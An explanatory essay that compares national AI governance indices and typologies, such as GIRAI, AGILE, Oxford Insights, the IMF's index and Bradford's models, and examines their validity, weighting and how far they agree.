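# How reliable are comparative classifications and indices of national AI governance

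## What these classifications and indices are, and what reliability means

Comparative classifications and indices of national AI governance compare how countries govern artificial intelligence. Some sort countries into a few named types, some list each country's laws and policies, and some give every country a score and a rank. Governance here means more than legislation. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, institutions, funding programmes and non-binding guidance, since governments use all of these to steer the development and use of AI. Universities, consultancies, newspapers and international organisations produce the comparisons, and governments are among their most interested readers.

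Classifications and indices can give results that look contradictory, as they do for China. In the legal scholar Anu Bradford's typology of digital regulation, China is "state-driven", the United States is market-driven and the European Union is rights-driven. China also ranks second to the United States in two indices of AI strength, Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and the Observer newspaper's Global AI Index. Stanford's tool gave China 36.95 points and the United States 78.60, according to *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (Outlook Business), and Taiwan News reported the Observer ranking. Yet China ranks only 42nd of 135 countries and jurisdictions in the 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), which is based on human rights (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026, *Global Index on Responsible AI*).

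These can all be right, because they concern different things. Bradford's label concerns who directs the digital economy. The two strength rankings mostly concern research, talent, investment and infrastructure, and GIRAI concerns what governments do to protect people from harm by AI. A result about one of these doesn't establish a result about another, so it would be a mistake to write, for example, that China is second in the world for AI regulation because it ranks second in AI strength.

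### Typologies, trackers and indices

A regulatory typology sorts countries into a few named kinds of AI regulation. Its creator picks the feature that seems to matter most, such as whether companies, the state or individual rights come first, and describes a pure case of each kind. The creator then reads the laws and practice of some countries and assigns each country to the nearest case. The resulting one-word label is easy to remember but leaves out everything about the country except the chosen feature.

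Countries can also be classified by their scores. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on their level of AI development and on the environment, instruments and effectiveness of their AI governance, then groups them into four types by their patterns of scores. The United States and China, which represent opposing models in Bradford's scheme, are both "All-round Leaders" here, along with Singapore and the United Kingdom. The two schemes group countries by different features, so a country's type is hard to interpret without knowing which features the scheme uses.

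A tracker is a list of laws, policies or events. Its builder decides what counts as an entry, searches official and news sources, records each item with a date and a link, and keeps adding to the list. The policy chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), contains such a timeline. Its entries for early 2025 are a White House order on American AI leadership, the first measures of the EU's AI Act taking effect, the Paris summit declaration that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, and an Nvidia "AI factory" in Africa. The timeline is a fair selection of what its heading calls "major global AI policy news", but counting its entries would not give a meaningful number of laws, because some of them are not laws.

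Even researchers who track only laws must decide what unit to compare. Prabhakar and colleagues argue against comparing countries by their best-known document, because doing so can hide both strengths and gaps. They instead compare policy portfolios, meaning all the official instruments a government uses to govern AI. Their protocol also calls for researchers to record how they searched, what evidence was missing and the date after which new laws and evidence no longer count.

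A composite index is a single score per country, which its builder makes by combining many separate indicators. An indicator is one measured item, such as whether a country requires impact assessments for AI systems. GIRAI is a good specimen because its builders published the whole recipe. As Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) explain in the methodology for *Global Index on Responsible AI*, the work ran roughly as follows:

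1. Researchers in each country searched for public evidence and filled in questionnaires. Across the 135 countries and jurisdictions they assessed 376 policy frameworks, 828 government initiatives and 615 initiatives by civil society organisations.
2. They coded the evidence, which means turning a legal text or other evidence into a category or number by a written rule. Reviewers checked the codes and sent questionnaires back for correction.
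3. The team rescaled the indicators to run from 0 to 100 (normalisation) and averaged them into three pillars: AI policy, civil society engagement and "enabling conditions", such as the rule of law.
4. It combined the pillars with weights of 60%, 10% and 30%.
5. It cut the total by 4% to 10% for countries where it had documented the government using AI systems that pose unacceptable risks to rights or democracy.

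Singapore, which took no such cut, shows the arithmetic. Its pillar scores are 36.76, 3.30 and 76.08, so its total is

0.6 × 36.76 + 0.1 × 3.30 + 0.3 × 76.08 = 45.21

About half of that total, 22.8 points, comes from the enabling conditions. The builders took these from existing datasets on matters such as cybersecurity, digital skills and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources. There are good reasons to include them, since a law does little where courts and regulators are weak. But a reader would be wrong to take 45.21 as a grade for Singapore's AI rules, because about half of it measures other things.

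The three products often build on one another. GIRAI's scores are based on what is effectively a tracker of frameworks and initiatives, and the AGILE types are based on index scores. If a researcher misses or misreads a law, the error carries into the score and then into the rank or type, where it is much harder to see.

### The main indices

Several organisations publish indices that people cite when they compare countries on AI. The oldest and broadest in the table below is the Government AI Readiness Index, whose latest edition Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) wrote for the British consultancy Oxford Insights. Two first appeared in 2026. The OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich market economies, published its index in February to track how countries carry out its own recommendation on AI. In July, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai released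 its *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026). The non-profit Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) publishes the AI and Democratic Values Index, whose fifth edition is *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025).

| Index | Producer | Edition | Countries | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | 2025 (8th edition, revised January 2026) | 195 | To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public? |
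| AI Preparedness Index | International Monetary Fund | 2024 | 174 | How prepared is the country to adopt AI? |
| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media and the Observer | 2025 (6th edition) | 93 | How much AI capacity does the country have? |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford HAI | 2025 | 36 | How strong is the country's AI ecosystem? |
| AGILE Index | A group of Chinese research institutes | 2025 (2nd edition) | 40 | Does the level of AI governance match the level of AI development? |
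| GIRAI | Global Center on AI Governance, South Africa | 2026 (2nd edition) | 135 | Does the government govern AI in ways that protect rights and the public interest? |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | CAIDP | 2025 (5th edition) | 80 | Do national AI policies and practices fit democratic values? |
| OECD.AI Index | OECD | 2026 (1st edition) | OECD members | How far has the country carried out the OECD's AI recommendation? |
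| Global AI Governance Index | Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Fudan University | 2026 | 40 | How does the country do on AI capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability? |

An index's title is a poor guide to what it measures. The AGILE Index and the Fudan index both have "governance" in their names, but they also give credit for AI capability. AI development is one of AGILE's four pillars, and capability carries a quarter of the weight in the Fudan index. A country can therefore score well on "governance" partly because it has strong laboratories. Conversely, the IMF's index is about readiness for AI adoption, but it includes regulation alongside digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and economic integration.

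An index can keep its title but change what it measures from one edition to the next. Through 2024, the Oxford Insights index measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. For 2025, Iida and colleagues widened the question to the one in the table, with 69 indicators in six groups, and China moved from 23rd to 8th. That rise may be due partly to changes in China and partly to the new question, but the two ranks alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed. Adeleke and colleagues changed GIRAI's method between its first and second editions, so they do not compare overall scores across the two, only individual pieces of evidence that mean the same thing in both.

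### Two distinctions between kinds of rules

Nearly every comparison depends on whether an instrument is binding, meaning that breaching it has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act is binding, so a company that provides a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and provide for human oversight. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, covers some of the same topics, but following it is voluntary.

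An instrument's name does not establish whether it is binding. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, but Prabhakar and colleagues note that it works through guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. Length and detail are not reliable signs either, since voluntary guidance can describe a practice more fully than a statute does. How the builder of an index or classification treats this distinction can change how whole regions compare. Adams and colleagues looked at each case in which a national framework covered one of their topics. The framework was non-binding in 78% of cases in the Global South, by which they mean developing economies, and in 42% of cases in developed economies. An index that only counted frameworks would miss this difference.

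Horizontal rules apply to AI across all sectors, and vertical rules apply to one sector or one kind of system. The AI Act is horizontal. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, which also appears in Stanford HAI's timeline, is vertical. Either kind of rule can be binding or non-binding. The NIST framework is horizontal and non-binding, while Utah's law is vertical and binding. The United States is awkward to classify because it has no comprehensive federal AI statute but has many binding state rules for particular uses. A researcher who searches only for a national horizontal law will find none and may wrongly report that the country has no AI law.

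### Validity and reliability

A label or score is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. Suppose an index has the indicator "has the national legislature passed a general AI statute?", and a reader uses the answer to judge whether companies face enforceable duties. Any two lawyers would answer yes for Japan and no for the United States. But Japan's statute has no penalties for private companies, while American states impose binding rules on some of them. The indicator is a valid measure of what national legislatures have passed, but not of what companies must do.

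Reliability in the narrow sense is whether a second coder, or a second run of the method, gives the same result. For example, two careful coders could disagree about whether China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, are horizontal or vertical. One could answer "vertical" because the Measures cover a single kind of system, and the other "horizontal" because companies in every sector offer services that generate text and images. A written instruction to code all rules for one kind of system as vertical would end the disagreement and make the coding reliable. But "vertical" might still be a poor description of how far the Measures reach into the Chinese economy, which is a question of validity.

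A measure can be perfectly reliable and still invalid. But it can hardly be valid without being reliable, because if the result depends on who did the coding, it is hard to see what it could be measuring. In ordinary speech, "reliable" is broader than either technical term and means something like "safe to depend on". Decision-makers usually want to know whether a score is reliable in this ordinary sense, which requires validity, technical reliability and some knowledge of what the score is for.

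### Reliable for which claim?

No index is reliable for every purpose. An investor who wants to know where AI research and capital are concentrated can get a fair answer from the Stanford ranking. But *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which explains the ranking's method, finds smaller countries such as Singapore among the leaders when the indicators are measured per person, so a claim that a country is strongest should say whether it adjusts for population. A company that wants to know whether it risks a fine in China can't learn that from a ranking. It needs the text of the rules, which a tracker may help it find.

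Claims about people's lives are the hardest for an index to support. GIRAI, for example, cannot show that people in one country are safer from harmful AI than people in another. Adeleke and colleagues rule out this use because the index does not directly assess whether measures work, or what AI systems do to human rights in practice. Prabhakar and colleagues describe a similar limit in their own framework, which covers what a policy provides on paper but not whether it is successfully enforced. GIRAI goes somewhat beyond what is on paper, since it counts some evidence of implementation, such as government programmes and oversight bodies.

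With a particular claim in hand, one can take the checks in an order that runs from the question behind the score to its effects in the world:

1. What does the label or score measure, and is that what the claim is about?
2. If it is a type, do the categories hold, or do countries fit several at once?
3. Does the description match the legal text? China's generative AI rules are a good test, because scholars have classified them in more than one way.
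4. How did the coders turn texts into numbers, and would other coders get the same ones? Comparative lawyers have already put older indices of national law through this check.
5. How far does the rank depend on the builder's choices, such as the weights?
6. Are the rules in force, and does anyone apply them?
7. What happens when governments act on the result? A ministry that wants a better rank may adopt whatever earns points, and the score can then rise without much change in how the country governs AI.

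## Checking what an index measures

The quickest way to check what a score measures is to skip the summary and open the list of indicators, which producers usually publish in a methodology note or annex. For a claim about AI regulation, the procedure is:

1. Find the edition and version that the score comes from.
2. Mark every item that concerns a rule about AI. To decide, imagine that a government adopts, repeals or rewrites such a rule, and ask whether the item's value would change. An item on whether the country requires impact assessments for AI systems would change. An item on AI patents, or on the general quality of regulation, would not.
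3. Mark doubtful items, such as national AI strategies and data protection laws, separately.
4. Work out what share of the total score each marked item carries, and add up the shares.

Many indices are averages of averages: items make up a dimension, dimensions make up a pillar, and pillars make up the total. In that case

weight of an item = pillar's share of the total × dimension's share of the pillar × item's share of the dimension

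If the total is near zero, the score can't support a claim about AI rules. Even with a high total, the index may measure regulation poorly if the coders misread the laws.

### AI rules in three indices

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* is the easiest to check because its documentation lists all 29 entries with their sources. The entries fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the score. The dimension titled "regulation and ethics" has two entries. One, from a World Economic Forum survey, measures how well people think the country's legal framework adapts to digital business models. The other combines government effectiveness with voice and accountability (roughly, whether citizens can choose and criticise their government). Both come from surveys of perceptions, and neither concerns AI rules. A country could therefore pass or repeal an AI statute without directly changing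 any entry in the index. The only entry that mentions AI counts scientific publications and patents, and it is worth about 4% of the score.

Guite (2024), an official of the Indian Economic Service, made the same complaint to an IMF forum, objecting that the regulation pillar of the IMF's index rests mainly on perceptions and ignores laws. *Responsible AI Readiness Index* proposes an alternative that scores the AI laws and policies of 175 countries directly. On its regulation pillar, 48% of the countries scored zero because they had no comprehensive national AI policy or framework. The IMF's "regulation and ethics" dimension still ranks such countries against one another because it measures the general quality of government. That makes it suitable for an index of readiness for AI adoption, but it can't support a claim about AI regulation.

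The 2025 Oxford Insights index takes more work. Iida and colleagues describe 69 indicators in 14 dimensions and six pillars, and they print every country's pillar scores, but their report contains neither the list of indicators nor the weights. Arithmetic can recover the pillar weights, because the report also gives some countries' total scores. The following weights reproduce the totals of eight countries to within a hundredth of a point:

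| Pillar | Weight |
|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% |
| Governance | 15% |
| AI infrastructure | 25% |
| Public sector adoption | 15% |
| Development and diffusion | 25% |
| Resilience | 10% |

For the United States, for example, they give

0.10 × 92.50 + 0.15 × 82.50 + 0.25 × 91.77 + 0.15 × 92.87 + 0.25 × 88.16 + 0.10 × 78.28 = 88.37

and the published total is 88.36. AI rules belong mainly in the governance pillar, so they probably carry no more than 15% of the score. The true share is likely to be lower, because the pillar also covers the government's own practices and structures. Some safety rules might sit under resilience, but even if that whole pillar consisted of rules, the share would only reach 25%. Infrastructure and the AI sector supply half of the score.

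Many papers still describe the older Oxford index, which had three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. In Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023), the "governance and ethics" dimension had five items: data protection law, cybersecurity, regulatory quality, accountability, and a national ethics framework. Only the ethics framework appears to be specific to AI. UCLA's *Data Critique*, a student-facing guide to the 2024 data, describes equal weights at every level and four dimensions in the government pillar. If the 2023 edition worked the same way, the ethics framework made up 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/60 of the score, or less than 2%. A national AI strategy, the only item in its dimension, would have made up 1/12, or about 8%. Publishing a strategy would then have counted five times as much as having an ethics framework, making it an obvious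 first step for any government that wanted a better rank.

The version of an index matters even within a single year. Oxford Insights published its 2025 results in December, then replaced them in January 2026 because some scores and ranks were wrong. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the December results, in which China ranked sixth with 75.55 points. In the corrected version, China ranks eighth, although the overall score calculated from its pillar scores is higher, at about 76.3 points.

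The AGILE Index has 43 indicators in 17 dimensions and four pillars. Laws and other rules fall under the governance instruments pillar. If the pillars have equal weight, AI rules would make up at most a quarter of the score, and AI development would make up another quarter. An exact figure would require checking each indicator.

### How far the indices agree

If several indices measured the same thing well, they would give countries similar scores. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compares seven indices by calculating the correlation between the published scores of each pair, using only the countries that both cover. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a straight upward line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means they lie on a straight downward line.

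| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
| AGILE and IMF | 0.72 |
| AGILE and Oxford | 0.50 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 |
| GIRAI and Stanford | −0.44 |

The average correlation was 0.47 (47%) across the first five indices compared: Oxford, IMF, Tortoise, Stanford and the OECD's Going Digital toolkit, which measures digitalisation in general. Adding AGILE and GIRAI lowered it to 0.33. With a correlation of 0.47, one index accounts for about 22% of the variation in another (0.47 squared). The figure doesn't mean that the indices agree on 47% of countries, or that their agreement is close to chance, which would give a correlation of about zero.

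Levy Yeyati also calculated each country's rank spread, which is its worst rank minus its best. The ranks behind the spreads are in his appendix:

| Index (number of countries) | China | India | United States | United Kingdom | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise (83) | 2 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 32 |
| Stanford (36) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Oxford (183) | 23 | 45 | 1 | 5 | 21 |
| OECD Going Digital (44) | 11 | 25 | 5 | 15 | 2 |
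| IMF (174) | 29 | 65 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| AGILE (40) | 1 | 34 | 2 | 5 | not covered |
| GIRAI, first edition (138) | 32 | 25 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Rank spread | 31 | 61 | 4 | 12 | 30 |

(The appendix gives the American rank on the Stanford index as 17. That must be a misprint for 1, because the United States has by far the highest Stanford score of the five and a rank of 17 would make its spread 16.)

These spreads look dramatic partly because the lists differ in length. India's worst rank, 65th on the IMF index, still puts it in the top 40% of 174 countries. Its 34th place on AGILE is a much worse relative position, since only six countries rank below it. Estonia is 32nd on both Tortoise and Stanford, which puts it in the upper half of Tortoise's list but near the bottom of Stanford's. Levy Yeyati adjusts for list length in a separate chart by converting ranks to relative positions, and anyone comparing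 ranks across indices should do the same.

### Why indices disagree

Levy Yeyati concludes that the indices rest on different ideas of readiness, and the indicator lists support this. China's ranks make a fair amount of sense given what each index contains. It ranks first or second on the three indices that give the most credit to AI development, and 29th on the IMF's, which includes capital controls, foreigners' freedom to visit, and voice and accountability.

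But indices also seem to disagree when they try to measure the same thing, so different concepts are probably not the whole explanation. Levy Yeyati compared only the parts of six indices that cover innovation and research, and the average correlation rose to 0.58, which is still far from 1. The comparison is imperfect because these parts differ in content. The IMF's innovation dimension also covers tariffs, trade barriers and bank credit, and its correlation with Stanford's research scores is 0.02. Without the IMF, the average for the remaining five is 0.62. Mismatched content therefore explains some of the disagreement about innovation, but apparently not most of it.

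The correlations also depend on which countries are sampled. Stanford covers only 36, none of them in Latin America according to Levy Yeyati, while Oxford and the IMF both cover well over 150, from the richest to the poorest. Correlations tend to be higher in a wide sample than among similar countries, because almost any two measures of national capacity will rank Denmark above Chad. Comparing 0.93 for Oxford and the IMF with 0.32 for the IMF and Stanford therefore mixes differences between the indices with differences between the samples. Recalculating every correlation on the countries that all the indices cover would fix this. Levy Yeyati does not report doing so, although he warns that coefficients from samples of different sizes are not directly comparable.

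The negative correlation between GIRAI and Stanford's index is weak grounds for concluding that countries with strong AI sectors neglect human rights. It rests on at most 36 countries, and for a random sample of that size the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.67 to −0.13. A few countries can also strongly affect the correlation. China and India score high on Stanford's index and low on GIRAI, while Estonia does the reverse. But the United States, which leads Stanford's index by a wide margin, is fifth on GIRAI.

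The comparison also mixes editions from 2023 to 2025. Levy Yeyati dates his Oxford data to 2023, but China's rank of 23rd comes from the 2024 edition. Using GIRAI's second edition, which ranks China 42nd, would widen the gap between China's highest and lowest ranks from 31 places to 41, though the change in GIRAI's method may account for much of the increase.

The rest may be error, and Iida and colleagues give a likely example from their own index. They believe it understates China's position because outside researchers have limited access to information about government initiatives and the use of AI there. China scores 49.02 on public sector adoption but at least 74 on every other pillar. If its true adoption score were 80, its total would rise to about 80.9, enough for second place. Nobody outside China can easily tell whether 80 is closer to the truth, and a low score looks the same whether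 it comes from missing evidence or poor performance.

### Why indices agree

The Oxford Insights and IMF indices share some data sources, so nearly identical scores don't mean that both are probably right. The IMF took its data from eight other institutions, including the World Bank, whose Worldwide Governance Indicators combine surveys and expert opinion on how well countries are governed. Oxford Insights used the same indicators for regulatory quality and accountability. Both indices also used the United Nations' data on online public services. According to UCLA, the 2024 Oxford index drew on World Economic Forum surveys as well, as the IMF's does. An error in any of these sources enters both indices and can make their scores agree even when both are wrong.

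In *Global indicators and AI policy*, Erkkilä (2023) found that three AI rankings took most of their data from existing measures and closely resembled older indices in composition, though they claimed to measure something new. The rankings were the Tortoise index, the Oxford index and an index of cities. Erkkilä compared them with four established measures of competitiveness, innovation, talent and human capital. He used the technical annexes of all seven to map which organisations supplied their data, then compared the concepts behind the indicators.

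Erkkilä attributes this partly to newcomers gaining credibility by checking their data and methods against established rankings. As a result, AI policy appears in the rankings mostly as a matter of competitiveness and talent, while legal regulation and ethics get little attention. His study came out before the IMF index, AGILE and GIRAI, so it is not evidence of how they were built. GIRAI is a partial exception because its researchers collect much of their own evidence. But it is not fully separate from the other indices. UCLA lists it among the sources of the 2024 Oxford index.

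National wealth is another common influence. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, income per person and a marker for Latin America and the Caribbean together explained 39% of the variation in Oxford scores and 43% in IMF scores, but only 3% in Stanford's. If Oxford and the IMF had nothing else in common, these two factors could produce a correlation of at most √(0.39 × 0.43), or about 0.41. The rest of their 0.93 correlation must come from something else, such as shared data or a real similarity in what they measure. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. For another comparison, Levy Yeyati's notes count 306 countries outside Latin America in the Oxford data, which is more than exist, so some countries probably appear more than once.

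The most useful numbers for AI governance are in his appendix, where he correlates individual parts of the indices. Oxford's "governance and ethics" and the IMF's "regulation and ethics" have a correlation of 0.85. This agreement must be mostly about the general quality of government, because only one of the seven items in the two parts, Oxford's ethics framework, appears to concern AI specifically. AGILE's governance instruments, which should be closer to AI policy, have a correlation of only 0.15 with Oxford's part and 0.31 with the IMF's.

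AGILE and the IMF's index nonetheless have an overall correlation of 0.72. They seem to agree mainly about which countries are technologically advanced. In Levy Yeyati's own figures, AGILE's development pillar has a correlation of 0.81 with the IMF's digital infrastructure scores and 0.78 with its innovation scores. He suggests instead that the indices agree because both emphasize robust institutions.

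For a rough global picture, the general quality of government is a usable stand-in for AI governance, because effective governments apparently adopt more AI frameworks. GIRAI's scores for government frameworks on responsible AI correlate at 0.73 with the IMF's "regulation and ethics" scores, even though the IMF counts no AI rules. (This is hard to reconcile with Levy Yeyati's statement that GIRAI is only weakly related to the other indices.) But that correlation leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, and the quality of government is a poor guide to any particular country. A capable government may decide not to regulate AI, and a government that scores badly on accountability may regulate it in detail.

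### Signs that the name and the content differ

Going through a full indicator list takes time, and some signs of trouble are visible sooner.

- The producer advises against the use one has in mind. The IMF says that its index should help to identify areas for improvement "rather than being used for ranking purposes", yet journalists and researchers rank countries by it.
- People draw conclusions from the title of a part. On its development blog, the World Bank reported that "regulation and ethics" was the top driver of better-than-expected AI preparedness in every income group, and recommended adaptive legal frameworks and ethical governance structures. The IMF data do include opinions on how adaptable the law is. They include nothing on structures for the ethical governance of AI.
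- A description leaves out a large part of the index. In the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), AGILE consists of 43 "legal, institutional and societal indicators", with no mention that one of its four pillars is AI development.
- Specialists file the index under another subject. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) places the Oxford and IMF indices under AI development and adoption, and GIRAI under governance and responsibility.
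- Countries whose laws are well known come out in an unexpected order. On Oxford's governance pillar, the United States has 82.50 points and Belgium 80.00, although the EU's AI Act applies in Belgium and the United States has no comparable federal statute. Iida and colleagues deliberately give credit for voluntary programmes as well as legislation, so this is no mistake on their part, but the pillar can't show where companies face the most binding rules.
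- The parts of a single score pull in opposite directions. In Levy Yeyati's figures, AGILE's governance environment has a correlation of −0.34 with its governance instruments and −0.23 with its governance effectiveness. Two countries can therefore have the same total for opposite reasons, and only the pillar scores will tell them apart.

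## Testing the types into which countries are sorted

A regulatory typology is harder to check than an index because it has no weights and often no list of indicators. Readers get a few labels, a description of each, and a list of the countries assigned to each. They can still test the typology by checking whether the labels fit countries whose laws they know.

### The main ways of sorting

The best-known labels are Anu Bradford's. Bradford (2024), in *Digital Empires*, an excerpt from her 2023 book of that name, describes three models for regulating the digital economy:

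- The United States has a market-driven model, which protects free speech, the free internet and incentives to innovate. The government should step in only to protect national security.
- China has a state-driven model. The government wants technological dominance while keeping social harmony and control over what citizens communicate.
- The European Union has a rights-driven model, in which the government steers the digital economy to protect fundamental rights and a fair marketplace.

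These are models of digital regulation in general. *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (Huq 2025), a review of the book, reports that Bradford's evidence for the American model includes the statute that shields online platforms from liability for their users' posts, weak antitrust enforcement, and campaigns for "internet freedom" abroad. None of this is about AI, so anyone who applies the label to AI law is assuming that the United States will treat AI much as it treated social media.

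Lawyers more often sort countries by legal form, asking whether rules are horizontal or vertical, and binding or voluntary. (Bradford uses "horizontal" for conflicts between states and "vertical" for conflicts between a state and foreign companies.) These distinctions work well for a single instrument but badly for a whole country. The EU, for instance, has both the binding AI Act and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, so whether its approach is binding depends on the instrument.

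Political scientists have also derived types from national AI strategies, the documents in which governments set out their plans for the technology. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, analysed the strategies that 22 countries and the EU had adopted by the end of 2020. They began with two questions. Does the state intervene strongly or weakly? And does it mainly control the risks of AI or stimulate its development? Combining the answers gives four types:

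| | Stimulates development | Controls risks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong intervention | Entrepreneurial state | Regulatory state |
| Weak intervention | Market-oriented state | Self-regulation-promoting state |

The researchers and their assistants found 1,829 policy measures in the strategies and coded them into nine kinds, such as direct regulations, public investments and certificates. For each type they specified which kinds should be common and which rare. A regulatory state should have many regulations, new institutions and monitoring measures, but few networking schemes. A market-oriented state should have few regulations and little public investment, but many financial incentives and certificates. A technique called fuzzy-set analysis then gave each strategy a score from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to each type. A score above 0.5 counts as a match. Some of the results were:

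| Strategy | Entrepreneurial | Market-oriented | Regulatory | Self-regulation-promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| European Union | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| France | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Indonesia | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Japan | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Luxembourg | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Russia | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Sweden | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
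| United States | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Another typology covers 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021 and sorts countries by whether the main theme of their strategy is development, control or promotion. Each country's type comes from averaging two results. The first comes from reading the strategy for 13 functions of the state, such as research, regulation and support for companies, each of which is assigned to one of the themes. The second comes from a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. The eight "development" countries, where the state leads, include China, Japan, South Korea and Russia. The "control" group consists mainly of EU members. The "promotion" group, where the government mostly creates good conditions for private companies, includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore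 and India.

### Ideal types and categories

Djeffal and colleagues call their four types ideal types in the sense of the sociologist Max Weber, meaning deliberate simplifications that no real country matches exactly. Comparing a country with an ideal type helps clarify where the country departs from it. A category, by contrast, is meant to describe countries and needs a rule for membership. For example, a country without a national AI statute does not belong in the category "countries with a national AI statute". No single fact refutes an ideal type in this way, though the type can turn out to be useless.

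Problems arise when someone uses a label from an ideal type as a category. For example, they might reason that the United States is market-driven, so a company there needs nobody's permission to release a model.

Bradford's own use falls somewhere between the two. She writes that each model has aspects of the others, and that the United States does not always favor markets, the Chinese state does not control everything, and the EU does not always put rights first. She claims that each jurisdiction "often falls back" on its founding principles when it faces a hard choice. Huq reads this as a claim about a central tendency and lists exceptions that Bradford records. Recent American presidents have protected domestic technology firms, China has a strict privacy statute, and European governments have used spyware against political opponents.

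The claim that governments tend to follow their models is factual, so it can be wrong. One way to test it would be to list the hard choices in advance and count how often each government chose what its model implies. Examples, however many, don't show how common the exceptions are.

### Four tests

1. **Single fit.** Does each country fit only one type? To find out, apply every definition to every country, including the types to which its creator did not assign it.
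2. **Agreement.** Do two coders who work separately from the same definitions and documents choose the same type? Some agreement comes from luck. With three equally common types, two coders who guessed would agree a third of the time.
3. **Stability.** Does the type survive a change of government? Use the same rule to classify documents from before and after the change.
4. **Prediction.** Does the type predict any particular rule? Write down what the type implies before looking up the law, since almost any law can be made to fit a broad label afterwards.

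A country that fits more than one type is a serious problem if the types are meant as categories, but not if they are ideal types, which are supposed to reveal mixtures. How well a type predicts a country's law matters most to someone who wants to infer the law from the type instead of reading it.

### Most countries fit several types

Only Indonesia, Denmark, Portugal and the EU matched exactly one of the four types in Djeffal and colleagues' analysis. Eighteen countries matched two, and Luxembourg matched three. Borderline scores explain only some of these multiple matches. Without the matches scored between 0.51 and 0.54, which the researchers call unstable, nine strategies match one type, 13 still match two, and the EU matches none.

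Ten strategies matched both the entrepreneurial and the regulatory type, which suggests that governments that invest heavily in AI also tend to plan rules for it. Djeffal and colleagues conclude that the main divide is between active and restrained states. This supports Bradford's contrast between market-driven and state-driven models, since the United States and China fall on opposite sides of that divide. It is also evidence against the popular idea that governments must choose between promoting AI and regulating it.

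Even the United States and China look less different when compared by who does the regulating. Wu (2025) finds signs that both are partly converging on a fragmentary approach, in which technology companies act as co-regulators alongside central and local authorities. According to Wu, the companies often exploit local protectionism and differences between jurisdictions to advance their interests. A typology based on who regulates might well put the two countries in the same group.

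### Would two coders agree?

Bradford bases her models on a long and detailed interpretation of each jurisdiction's policies, but their short definitions come without a coding rule that a second coder could apply. Djeffal and colleagues used codebooks and trained their assistants, but in the article itself they give no figure for how often the coders agreed, and they leave the details of the coding to an online appendix.

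A rougher check is to compare the two strategy-based typologies where they cover the same countries. They broadly agree on the best-known cases. In both, the state leads in China, Japan and South Korea, and private companies lead in the United States. But they disagree sharply about some others:

- The topic model assigned more than 70% of Sweden's strategy to "control". Djeffal and colleagues gave Sweden 0.18 for resemblance to a regulatory state, the lowest score of all 23. Estonia shows the same conflict, with more than 70% for "control" and a regulatory score of 0.25.
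- Russia is a "development" country, where the state is supposed to take the leading role. But it scores only 0.10 as an entrepreneurial state and 0.68 as a self-regulation-promoting one. Djeffal and colleagues counted only measures in the strategy, and so left out Russia's state-owned companies, which reportedly had a big part in writing it.

The two teams followed different rules, so this isn't strictly a test of agreement. But it shows that a label such as "control" can depend heavily on the rule used to assign it. Some features of these rules probably affected the results in ways that have little to do with AI governance.

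In Djeffal and colleagues' scheme, the number of measures in a country's strategy seems to have a large effect on how the country is classified. The average strategy contained about 80 measures. Austria's contained 10, and France's and Sweden's 21 each, and all three countries were classified as market-oriented and self-regulation-promoting. The strategies of China, Japan, Hungary, South Korea, the Czech Republic and Cyprus each contained more than 100, and all six countries matched the entrepreneurial type. A short strategy can easily look like the plan of a restrained state because it proposes little of anything. France's classification is the most doubtful. Djeffal and colleagues list it among the countries whose strategies predominantly propose direct regulation, yet its regulatory score is only 0.33.

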